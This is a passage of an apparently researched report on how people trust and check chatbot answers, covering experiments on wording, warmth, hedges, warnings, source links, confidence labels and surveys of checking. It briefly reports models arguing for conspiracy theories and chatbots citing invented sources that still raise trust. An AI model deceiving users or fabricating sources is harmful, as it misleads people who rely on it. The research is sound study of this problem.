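| Language | How often people relied on emphatic openings | Share of GPT-4o's emphatic answers that were wrong | Estimated chance that an emphatic answer is wrong and believed |
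|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The last column is a rough estimate. The error rates come from multiple-choice questions and the reliance rates from geography, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that people would believe wrong answers as readily as right ones, which an experiment without visible answers can't test.

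GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but the same bilingual people relied on hedged openings more often in Japanese. They apparently took "I think" as politeness rather than a sign of doubt. A developer that tested its hedges only in English would therefore overestimate how well they work in Japanese.

Rathi and colleagues report that people rely more on plain statements, such as "The answer is", than on emphatic ones. This fits the finding in *Relying on the Unreliable* that raters disliked hedges more than they liked certainty. A false answer can therefore persuade without emphatic wording. Models rarely express any degree of confidence unless asked, so most of their false answers are plain statements, the form people rely on most.

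There is good evidence that people rely more on answers without hedges than on hedged ones, but little sign that making a plain answer sound more confident by adding "definitely" increases reliance further.

### A warm chatbot and a polite one

Yazan and colleagues tested warmth in a more realistic setting. They gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot gave every participant three right answers and three wrong ones, and participants could search the web or use any other source. Half of them used a neutral chatbot, while the other half got the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the subject further.

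The errors were realistic because they came from confusions that real chatbots make. When asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, the chatbot sometimes answered Asian elephants. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, which passed the test in a 2001 study, five years before the more famous elephant result.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one. This estimate is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from an 8% rise in the odds to a nearly fourfold rise. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy. Both results can hold because each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

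Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth increased agreement significantly only when the chatbot was wrong. They suggest that people who find conflicting sources rely on the chatbot's friendly tone to decide. But warmth raised agreement with right answers by almost as much, and that result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). A simpler explanation is that people agree a little more with a friendly chatbot whether or not it is right.

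Even so, the finding matters because the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warmer also made more errors. If both results hold in real products, making a chatbot friendlier will produce more false answers and lead users to reject a smaller share of them.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found what looks like the opposite. They gave a 30-question quiz to 196 students at Clemson University and cadets at West Point. Some had no help, while others used a simulated chatbot, either neutral or polite in tone, that answered 21 questions correctly and hallucinated on the other nine. After each question, the program told people whether their answer was right.

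People who used the polite chatbot fell for fewer hallucinations. Pak and colleagues report rates of 0.20 for the polite version and 0.25 for the neutral one. These appear to be shares of all 30 questions rather than of the nine hallucinations, because otherwise the parts don't add up to the quiz scores. The last two rows of the table convert them on that basis.

| | No chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
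|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76 | 68 | 52 |
| Quiz score | 39% | 68% | 69% |
| Right answers accepted, out of 21 | – | about 19 | about 19 |
| Hallucinations accepted, out of 9 | – | about 7.5 | about 6 |

On this reading, politeness doubled the share of hallucinations that people resisted, from about a sixth to a third. Pak and colleagues call the effect modest, and overall quiz scores barely differed. The high numbers in the last row matter at least as much as the difference between them, because people who had just seen the chatbot make several mistakes still accepted most of the next ones.

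It was reasonable for the students to trust the chatbot, though. A student who accepted every answer would have scored 70%, slightly better than either group did and far better than the students without a chatbot. Readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues also tended to trust the model, choosing its answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. People need a better signal of which answers are wrong, because without one, being more suspicious in general mostly leads them to reject more right answers.

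Politeness helped while warmth seemed to hurt, perhaps because the two treatments had little in common. The polite chatbot did not gush or use emojis. Its answers contained phrases such as "With respect", and they were often stiff, since the researchers had asked for text that was less conversational and more like an encyclopedia. One hallucination credited the design of Hearst Castle in California to an invented Italian immigrant, and the polite version ended with the remark that his role "warrants polite further inquiry". This is close to a hedge, and the odd wording might also make anyone read more closely.

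Pak and colleagues suspect that the polite wording drew more attention, since people in that group found the task more mentally demanding. They also mention that the effect might come from novelty, in which case it would fade as people got used to the style. If either explanation is right, the experiment supports the idea that smooth prose is risky, because people questioned the chatbot with the more awkward wording. It gives developers little reason to expect that politeness alone will protect users.

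### Does knowing the subject help?

Expertise protects readers from errors about facts they already know. Someone who knows that Julia Morgan designed Hearst Castle will not believe that somebody else did. But the Radboud result suggests that general knowledge of a subject often doesn't help a reader catch an error about a detail she doesn't know. Magnus's experience with ChatGPT and the obscure philosophical thesis fits this result.

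Feeling knowledgeable about a topic may even make people more susceptible to a chatbot's errors. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they were familiar with a topic were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When it was wrong, a one-standard-deviation increase in familiarity cut the odds of a correct answer by about a third.

However, people rated their familiarity after seeing the chatbot's answer, so some may have felt familiar with the topic because the answer had just explained it. The quiz by Pak and colleagues makes this plausible. Students randomly assigned a chatbot rated their own knowledge higher than students without one, at about 2.7 versus 1.9, so access to the chatbot apparently made them feel better informed.

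Knowledge about chatbots looks more promising than knowledge about the topic. People who said they understood more AI terms did better when the chatbot was wrong, and a typical step up in that self-rating went with about 50% higher odds of a correct answer. They did not do significantly worse when the chatbot was right. They were no more likely to consult other sources, so Yazan and colleagues think they were better at weighing what they found. This finding too rests on self-ratings, and nobody in the experiment was trained, so it doesn't establish that a course on chatbots would have the same effect.

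None of these studies gave the same false answers to real specialists and to laypeople. Such an experiment could ask pharmacists and their customers to judge the same statements about drug doses, with some errors in the pharmacists' everyday work and others at the edge of it. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that most of their participants could not answer alone, which suited their purpose but did not test whether expertise helps. Until someone runs such a comparison, a company should not assume that professional users will catch its product's mistakes.

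### How far the results carry over to everyday use

Participants in these experiments had very little at stake. Yazan and colleagues paid a bonus of 10 pence per question, and the students in the quiz by Pak and colleagues received course credit. A tenant facing eviction has far more reason to check an answer. But the experiments also kept reminding participants that an answer might be wrong, by asking them to rate the chatbot's expertise or estimate the probability that it was right, which almost nobody does at home. The low stakes probably made people less careful than usual and the reminders more careful, so it is hard to say which way the results are biased.

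The participants were also unusual, since people who take online studies for money are used to following instructions and may expect a trick. In the warmth experiment, participants had to install a browser extension that recorded which pages they visited, and most people quit when they learned this. Those who stayed may care less about privacy or be more comfortable with technology.

Most of the experiments tested isolated questions, but people often talk to chatbots at length. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied whole conversations. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case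 for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterward.

This danger differs from hallucination because these models were allowed to lie and were trying to persuade, while a hallucinating chatbot usually just gives a wrong detail, such as a date, in passing. But the study is evidence against the optimistic objection that people would see through false claims by themselves if they had time to talk and ask questions.

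Some other results are more reassuring. A later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments, and instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. True arguments considerably improved the social media posts that participants wrote as an exercise, but false ones had little effect on them, so a person's belief can apparently shift without her passing the claim on.

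The results also depend on how researchers choose the errors. Pak and colleagues asked chatbots to invent plausible falsehoods, so their experiment didn't test absurd ones, which people would catch more easily. Yazan and colleagues planned to take all their questions from a public collection of answers that users had judged bad, but newer models got most of those questions right. They had to write five of their six questions themselves, looking for cases where reliable-looking sources disagreed. This suggests that the errors remaining in better models may be the hardest to catch, because anyone who checks them will find websites making the same mistake.

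The most serious limit of these experiments is that the chatbots were wrong so often. The error rate was 30% in the politeness experiment, 50% in the warmth experiment, and 37% to 50% for the models Steyvers and colleagues used. GPT-5-thinking made a major error in only about 5% of its answers to ordinary prompts. If the accuracy paradox holds, people should be less alert when using a product that reliable. Researchers who study other automated systems call a similar pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

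If the effect applies to chatbots, these experiments underestimate how often people miss errors in a product that rarely makes them. Testing this at an error rate of 5% would require each participant to read about 180 answers to encounter nine hallucinations, the number Pak and colleagues included in a 30-question quiz.

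## Experiments on warnings, hedges, sources and checks

Developers control what appears alongside a chatbot's answer, though not how carefully people read it. Researchers have tested permanent warnings, opening doubtful answers with "I'm not sure", links to sources, coloured highlighting of uncertain passages, and buttons for checking an answer. Hedges and accurate links help people reject some wrong answers, while permanent warnings do very little. Even with the better designs, people still miss many wrong answers.

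Trust ratings are hard to interpret on their own because lower trust is an improvement only if the answer was false. A design that made people distrust everything would just replace the mistake of believing false answers with the mistake of rejecting true ones.

### Standing warnings

Chatbots commonly display a permanent notice. In January 2026, ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." The same notice appears with right and wrong answers, so it can't help a reader decide which ones to check.

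In October 2023, researchers in Germany tested a more pointed notice in an experiment with 508 adults. They asked participants to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then showed them all the same conversation with a chatbot called ChatAI. About half first read a notice about the chatbot's unknown data sources and possible quality problems.

The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Many people apparently overlooked the notice, since 55% of participants failed a question about what they had learned about the data sources. Excluding them did not change the result.

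However, everything in the conversation was true, so people who kept trusting the chatbot made no mistake. The experiment suggests that people overlook or discount general notices, but it can't show whether a notice helps anyone catch a falsehood.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 Americans each rate the accuracy of 18 answers from GPT-3.5: six true, six subtly false and six blatantly false. For a question about the sun's colour in space, the true answer was white, the subtly false one was pale violet, and the blatantly false one was neon green, supposedly a secret that space agencies guard closely. About half of the participants saw, with every answer, a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

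| Type of answer | Average rating without a warning (1 to 5) | Average rating with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers without changing ratings of true ones, as a warning should. But the effect was small, and it was smaller for subtle errors, where people most need help. Even with the warning, people rated subtly false answers slightly above the middle of the scale. The warning made people click "dislike" more often but had little effect on how likely they were to share the answers.

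The two experiments are compatible, because neither found that a warning much changed people's opinion of true answers. Nahar and colleagues also tested their warning under unusually favorable conditions, since it appeared with each answer just as people were judging accuracy. Someone who has seen the same line in ChatGPT for years has probably stopped reading it. The line may still help OpenAI in court, whether or not it helps readers.

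### Hedges

A hedge can be more useful than a standing warning because it can appear on only some answers. Models rarely hedge unless asked, as Rathi and colleagues noted, so researchers usually have to add the hedges themselves.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports the best experiment of this kind. The researchers gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers, with links, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which had got four right and four wrong. For two of these three groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge in half the answers. One of the two saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other impersonal ones such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

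| Group | Accuracy on questions the AI got right | Accuracy on questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90% | 48% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 89% | 40% |

When the AI was wrong, first-person hedges reduced the share of people who also answered incorrectly from 67% to 52%, without lowering overall accuracy on the questions it got right. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect. People without AI did better than the other groups on the questions the AI got wrong. They also worked faster, averaging 1.6 minutes per question, compared with 2.1 for people who saw unhedged answers.

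The hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, making them equally likely to appear on right and wrong answers. They seem to have worked by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers should help more.

Badly placed hedges have a cost, which shows up when one compares hedged and unhedged answers within the same group. In the first-person group, hedging a right answer lowered people's accuracy by 3 or 4 percentage points, and hedging a wrong answer raised it by about 8. This gives a rough rule for when a hedge is worthwhile:

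w > L ÷ (L + kG)

Here w is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the accuracy people lose when a right answer has a hedge, G is the accuracy they gain when a wrong answer has one, and k is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a first-person hedge does more good than harm only when the chance of a wrong answer is above roughly 30%. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad, as it might be for a drug dose, the threshold falls to about 4%.

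These thresholds are only illustrative, because the estimates behind them are imprecise and come from an exploratory analysis. But they suggest why a chatbot that is right 95% of the time shouldn't hedge every answer. For most questions, the harm from making users doubt right answers would outweigh the benefit from making them doubt wrong ones.

The experiment also offers a test of the GPT-4 system card's concern that hedging makes unhedged errors more convincing. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, participants' accuracy was 44% in the first-person group, 33% in the impersonal group, and 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. So there was no sign of the problem in a 20-minute session, though people might need weeks with a product before they take the lack of a hedge to mean that an answer is reliable.

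A company may have a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they work best. They lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal hedges did not lower it. One participant said the system was too "non-committal" to trust.

### Whether the words match the model

Readers respond strongly to small changes in wording, as Steyvers and colleagues also found. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". These rates are all multiples of 4%, which would fit about 25 ratings per phrase, so some of the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" may be chance. Still, a developer can't assume that phrases with similar dictionary meanings will have similar effects.

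A model may also use these phrases differently from people. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiles 115 expressions of uncertainty from psychology research, each with an average of 336 human ratings. For instance, people take "toss-up" to mean a 50% chance and "definite" to mean 99%. Duan and colleagues then instructed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such expressions in their answers.

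Interpreted with their usual human meanings, the expressions predicted which answers were right better than chance in seven of eight tests. They did worse than chance in the eighth, which used GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems. The models also tended to use words such as "possible" when they were less uncertain than a person would be, so a reader who took the words in their usual sense would doubt some answers more than necessary. Duan and colleagues can correct for this by calculating what each expression means for a particular model, but readers don't have those results.

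Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used human ratings to train a small program that scores how confident an answer's wording sounds, then compared the scores with the models' accuracy. When GPT-5 mini answered SimpleQA questions without instructions to hedge, its confidence scores and accuracy differed by an average of 48 percentage points. Telling the model to hedge when it was unsure reduced the gap to 34 points.

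Wording was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. On questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-5 mini's wording scored 0.54 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. With the instruction to hedge, it scored 0.60. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Readers pay attention to hedges, so the main job for developers is to make hedges a better guide to which answers are wrong. It helped when Tao and colleagues further trained a small Qwen model on examples of suitable wording.

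### Links to sources

Most major chatbots now offer links, as do AI summaries in search results. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 searches across seven countries. Google displayed an AI summary for 51% of health searches and 49% of searches worded as questions, but only 1% of searches that mentioned Covid. The Covid figure suggests that Google can choose to withhold summaries on sensitive subjects, which is a form of abstention.

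Li and Aral then showed summaries from Google to 4,927 people, a representative sample of American adults. Adding links made people more trusting of the summaries and more willing to share them. Broken links and links to sources that the AI had invented raised trust as much as accurate links did. The increase was larger among people with less education.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, which tested a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Opening a random citation would expose it, but it can still reassure readers who don't check.

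These results concern trust, but links look better in an experiment on decisions. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans hard questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

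| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's false answers often sounded more plausible than its true ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both. Links made people more likely to accept true answers and less likely to accept false ones, and people accepted true answers more often than false ones only when the answers had links. The benefit of links was smaller when the answer also had an explanation, as most chatbot answers do.

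Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, while 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. Those who did click spent about twice as long on the question. When Theta was wrong, people rejected its answer 37% of the time if they had opened a link, 24% if they had links but ignored them, and 19.5% if they had no links.

Overall, links raised the share of errors that people caught, *c* in the formula for expected harm, from 19.5% to about 27%. But people who had opened a mostly accurate source still gave the chatbot's wrong answer 63% of the time. Perhaps they opened a page that didn't settle the question, or read it too quickly. Ordinary products probably do worse because their links are less reliable, as the broadcasters' audit showed.

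People's own accounts of their checking are also unreliable. In the medical experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, participants clicked on a link for about a third of the questions but reported basing their answer on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some may have counted reading the list of links. One participant explained that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it.

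A simple improvement may be to show an extract from the source inside the chat. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) liked designs that did this because they could see what supported each claim without leaving the page. DeepMind's Sparrow had already shown such extracts in 2022. However, the chatbot could still pick a misleading passage.

### Confidence labels and coloured passages

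A product can attach a label such as "high confidence" or "85%" to an answer instead of hedging in a sentence. Warren and colleagues ran the largest test of such labels, with 5,151 American adults. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the wrong answers were potentially harmful, including one that recommended starting a blood-pressure drug at five times the usual starting dose.

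On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. Answers with a high-confidence cue averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence cue 3.62. The researchers had assigned the cues without regard to accuracy, so an arbitrary cue affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The researchers found no sign that the cues had less influence when the answer was wrong. Both differences were small, and many of the cue designs did no better than showing no cue.

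Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people about what "confidence" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Eight interviews are too few to establish how common these readings are, but a user with the last one would treat even a calibrated label as a reason not to check.

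When Warren and colleagues revealed that an answer was wrong, people lost more trust in the chatbot if it had shown high confidence. The researchers therefore suggest labels err on the side of caution. This would limit the damage from confident mistakes, but it would also put low-confidence labels on more right answers.

Colouring marks the particular words a reader should doubt. This would be useful in a long answer, where a single hedge at the start doesn't show which of forty claims is weak. Li and Aral tested colouring by showing some people a summary with low-confidence passages marked in orange, and others a version that also marked high-confidence passages in green. Both versions made people trust the summary less and want to share it less.

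Li and Aral conclude that showing confidence reduces trust, whether the confidence is high or low. But nobody in their experiment saw a summary with only green markings, so the orange passages may have caused the whole effect. A fall in overall trust also doesn't show whether people doubted the right sentences. Li and Aral also displayed random figures for how many users had found a summary helpful. High figures raised trust and low ones reduced it, so readers evidently respond to signals unrelated to accuracy.

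In the Netherlands, Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, showed 606 people a video in which a first responder asks a chatbot about an emergency. Some participants were told beforehand that the chatbot was right about 75% of the time, and some of these also saw more and less certain passages in different shades of blue. Neither the figure nor the colours significantly changed people's trust. Only about half to two-thirds of those who received the reliability information remembered it minutes after watching the video.

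Other studies have been more positive. Kellij and Kerstholt cite one in which colouring made people more accurate when they looked for information. Warren and colleagues cite another in which highlighting uncertain passages led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Colouring has some promise, but its usefulness depends largely on whether the software marks the right words, which experiments on trust alone don't test.

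Marking contradictions in answers would be sensible. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one false answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations and 70% of those whose explanations contradicted themselves in this way, which is a high rate for errors that anyone could catch by reading closely. Software that pointed out the conflicting numbers might lower that rate, though Kim and colleagues did not test this.

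### A button for checking

A product can also do some of the checking. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people, telling them they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list, received a false answer and rated its credibility. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

Liao and Sundar varied two things at random. The assistant's style was either highly conversational or less so, and people saw one of four versions of the interface:

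- one with no way to check the answer;
- one with a small icon warning that the information might be wrong;
- one with a checking button that they had to click before continuing;
- one with a checking button that they could ignore.

The buttons let people see whether evidence supported the answer. Liao and Sundar modelled the process on the way human fact-checkers work.

The more conversational style made even absurd claims more credible. Liao and Sundar think it did so by suppressing a common belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment.

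According to McVerry, the warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had links. The difference may be because clicking a single clearly labelled button is less work than reading three web pages, and because people trying out a new product may be curious about its features.

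But people chose whether to click the button. Someone who already doubts that ginger beats chemotherapy has more reason to check, and would probably have given the claim a low rating anyway. The lower trust among those who clicked may therefore reflect doubts they already had as well as what they found. The same problem affects Ding and colleagues' finding that people who checked citations trusted the answers less.

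The compulsory button offers a fairer comparison because participants were randomly assigned to it, but McVerry's account does not separate its effect from the optional button's. A compulsory check would also be tiresome in a product people use thirty times a day, and they might learn to click through it as they do with cookie notices.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so the experiment can't show how checking affects trust in true answers. Ideally, a check would increase that trust, but this depends on the checking system being more accurate than the chatbot and not making the same mistakes. In Full Fact's tests, several chatbots made the same mistakes.

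### What developers' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on how their models should express uncertainty. The 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The medical experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…* can be used to check this ranking. The ranges below cover both kinds of hedge, and for "no answer" they cover the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong.

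| Outcome, from best to worst in the Model Spec | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 92–95% |
| Hedged right answer | 83–89% |
| No answer | 65–78% |
| Hedged wrong answer | 48–52% |
| Confident wrong answer | 33–44% |

The order is the same. In particular, people did worse with a hedged wrong answer than with no AI, so hedging does not justify guessing. However, nearly everyone in the group without AI searched the internet. Getting no answer from a model may be less useful to someone who has nowhere else to look.

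The Model Spec also advises models to express uncertainty when that uncertainty would or should change what the user does, and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the threshold for a useful hedge falls as wrong answers become more harmful. The Model Spec generally recommends everyday language over percentages, which seems reasonable given how differently people interpreted a confidence score in the interviews by Warren and colleagues.

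Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants for Claude, gives much the same guidance in more general terms. The January 2026 version says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also discourages needless caveats, which is wise, since hedging a right answer has a downside.

Both sets of rules are sound, but publishing them does not ensure that models follow them. OpenAI had published its ranking months before Tao and colleagues found a 48-point gap between GPT-5 mini's wording and its accuracy. Neither company's document sets a numerical target for that gap, so outsiders can't tell when a model has broken the rule. The rules also mainly cover the model's words, while the product team decides whether a link opens an extract or a button stands out.

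### The choices compared

The evidence best supports combining first-person hedges on answers that are likely to be wrong with links that support the claims. As with the experiments on style, this evidence comes from unusually error-prone chatbots, so these designs may work less well in current products. Half of the answers were wrong in the experiments on hedges and links, two-thirds were wrong in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, and all were wrong in the one by Liao and Sundar.

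| Choice | Evidence | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Standing warning | Nahar and colleagues found slightly lower ratings for false answers and no change for true ones | People stop noticing it, and it appears on right and wrong answers alike |
| Hedge | In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, first-person hedges raised accuracy from 33% to 48% on questions the AI got wrong | The model hedges right answers and states wrong ones plainly |
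| Links to sources | Kim and colleagues found that links cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68%, or from 83% to 77% with an explanation | Most people don't open them, and Li and Aral found that false links raise trust too |
| Confidence label | Warren and colleagues found small effects on ratings | A wrong answer gets a high-confidence label, or readers think someone has already checked it |
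| Coloured passages | Li and Aral found lower trust; Kellij and Kerstholt found no change | Readers doubt the whole answer or ignore the colours |
| Checking button | Liao and Sundar found lower trust in false claims among people who clicked | The people who most need to check may be the least likely to click |

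## Surveys and browsing records: how often people check

Participants in the experiments knew that researchers were studying how they judged answers. Researchers can learn what people do at home and at work by surveying them or recording which pages they open. In surveys, people say they are fairly wary of AI answers, and most say they click through to a website at least sometimes. But in browsing records from March 2025, people opened a source cited in Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. People probably check less than they say, but nobody has measured how many of the unchecked answers were wrong.

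### What people say about trust

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked about AI answers in several large surveys. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, covered chatbots and search summaries in general, while Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) dealt with health. Two surveys from 2025 asked more directly about trust and accuracy: Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* and Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*

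| Dates | Adults surveyed | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 August 2025 | 5,153 | How much people who have seen AI search summaries trust them | 53% at least some, including 6% a lot; 46% not much or not at all |
| 20–26 October 2025 | 5,111 | How accurate people find the health information they get from chatbots | 18% highly accurate; 23% not too or not at all accurate |
| 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 | Whether "I don't trust them to give accurate information" is a reason for not using chatbots | 45% of non-users called it a major reason, 30% a minor one |
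| 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | "How helpful is the health and medical information" that people get from chatbots | 46% extremely or very helpful; 48% somewhat; 5% not too or not at all |

The June answers look much more favourable than the October ones, but they rate helpfulness rather than accuracy, and a person who has not noticed an error will probably still call the answer helpful. In the October survey, 65% of people who get health information from doctors and other providers called it highly accurate, so chatbot users seem to know they are using a weaker source.

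Distrust also keeps many people from using chatbots at all. About half of the adults in the February survey didn't use them, so a survey of users leaves out many of the people most likely to doubt an answer. Search summaries, however, reach people who never chose to consult an AI. In February, 60% said they read such summaries, 30% said they did not, and 10% were not sure and so are unlikely to have checked one.

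### What people say about checking

None of those questions was about whether people check. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. KPMG (2025), the professional services firm that worked on the study with the University of Melbourne, reports that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% have made mistakes in their work because of AI.

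The question was about work. University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) give its wording in their Australian results, where 57% of Australians said they had "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy". The 66% is a share of people, so it does not mean that two-thirds of answers go unchecked. Someone who once pasted in a paragraph unread may count the same as someone who never checks anything.

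Few people would say they had been careless if they hadn't, so the true share may be higher. The figure for mistakes is almost certainly too low, because it includes only mistakes that people know about.

Another result is that only 46% of people are willing to trust AI systems. Some people surely rely on systems they distrust, but the 46% and the 66% don't show how many, because the first figure describes people in general and the second describes AI at work.

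For health, the closest survey question to one about checking is whether people followed up with a doctor or other professional after asking AI. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had asked about their physical health, 58% followed up with a professional, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health, according to TribLive.

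People who see a doctor after using a chatbot may be going because their symptoms got worse, not to check its answer. If a chatbot's answer wrongly indicates nothing is the matter, the patient may never go. This is a realistic danger, because 29% of the chatbot users in Pew's June survey said they used one to help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider.

A later KFF poll found that 36% of people who get health information from social media usually follow up with a doctor, and 35% usually consult another online source. These figures do not cover chatbot users. Most users of social media and chatbots felt able to tell true information from false, and KFF suggested that this might be why few people check. Steyvers and colleagues found that the readers they tested had little of this ability, at least with chatbots' answers to hard questions.

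The most reassuring claims about checking come from a survey of 1,000 American adults for a digital marketing agency, reported in *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview* (Tobitt, 2025). In the survey, 13.3% said they click a website link every time after reading an AI Overview, 30.5% said often, 41.5% sometimes, 10.3% rarely and 4.4% never.

### What people do after a search

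Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data from 900 American adults who agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. Pew looked at the next page each person opened. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other rows.

| Next step | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
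|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to another site | about 65% | about 69% |

Most of the summaries (88%) cited at least three sources, so a shortage of links does not explain the 1% rate. The rate is also far lower than in Liao and Sundar's experiment, where nearly half of the people offered the optional checking button clicked it.

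These records are hard to reconcile with the answers people gave in the marketing agency's survey. People clicked a link of any kind on about 9% of the pages with a summary. If everyone sees the same number of summaries, and the 13.3% who say they click every time really do, the rate would be about 13% even if nobody else ever clicked. If "often" means half the time and "sometimes" means one time in five, the survey answers imply a rate of about 37%, four times what Pew recorded.

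Differences between the two studies may explain part of this gap. They covered different people, five months apart, and the survey asked about summaries that people had read, while Pew also counted pages where people may have scrolled past the summary. However, people in the medical experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…* also overstated their checking, and in that study the researchers could compare the same participants' claims and clicks.

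Pew's method is imperfect too. Pew identified which searches produced a summary by rerunning them in April, so some people may have seen a different page in March. It also collected no more than three sources per summary and would have missed clicks on any others. But even if Pew missed half of the clicks, the true rate would be only about 2%.

The table doesn't show that summaries cause people to click less. Google displayed them for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website and would click on it with or without a summary.

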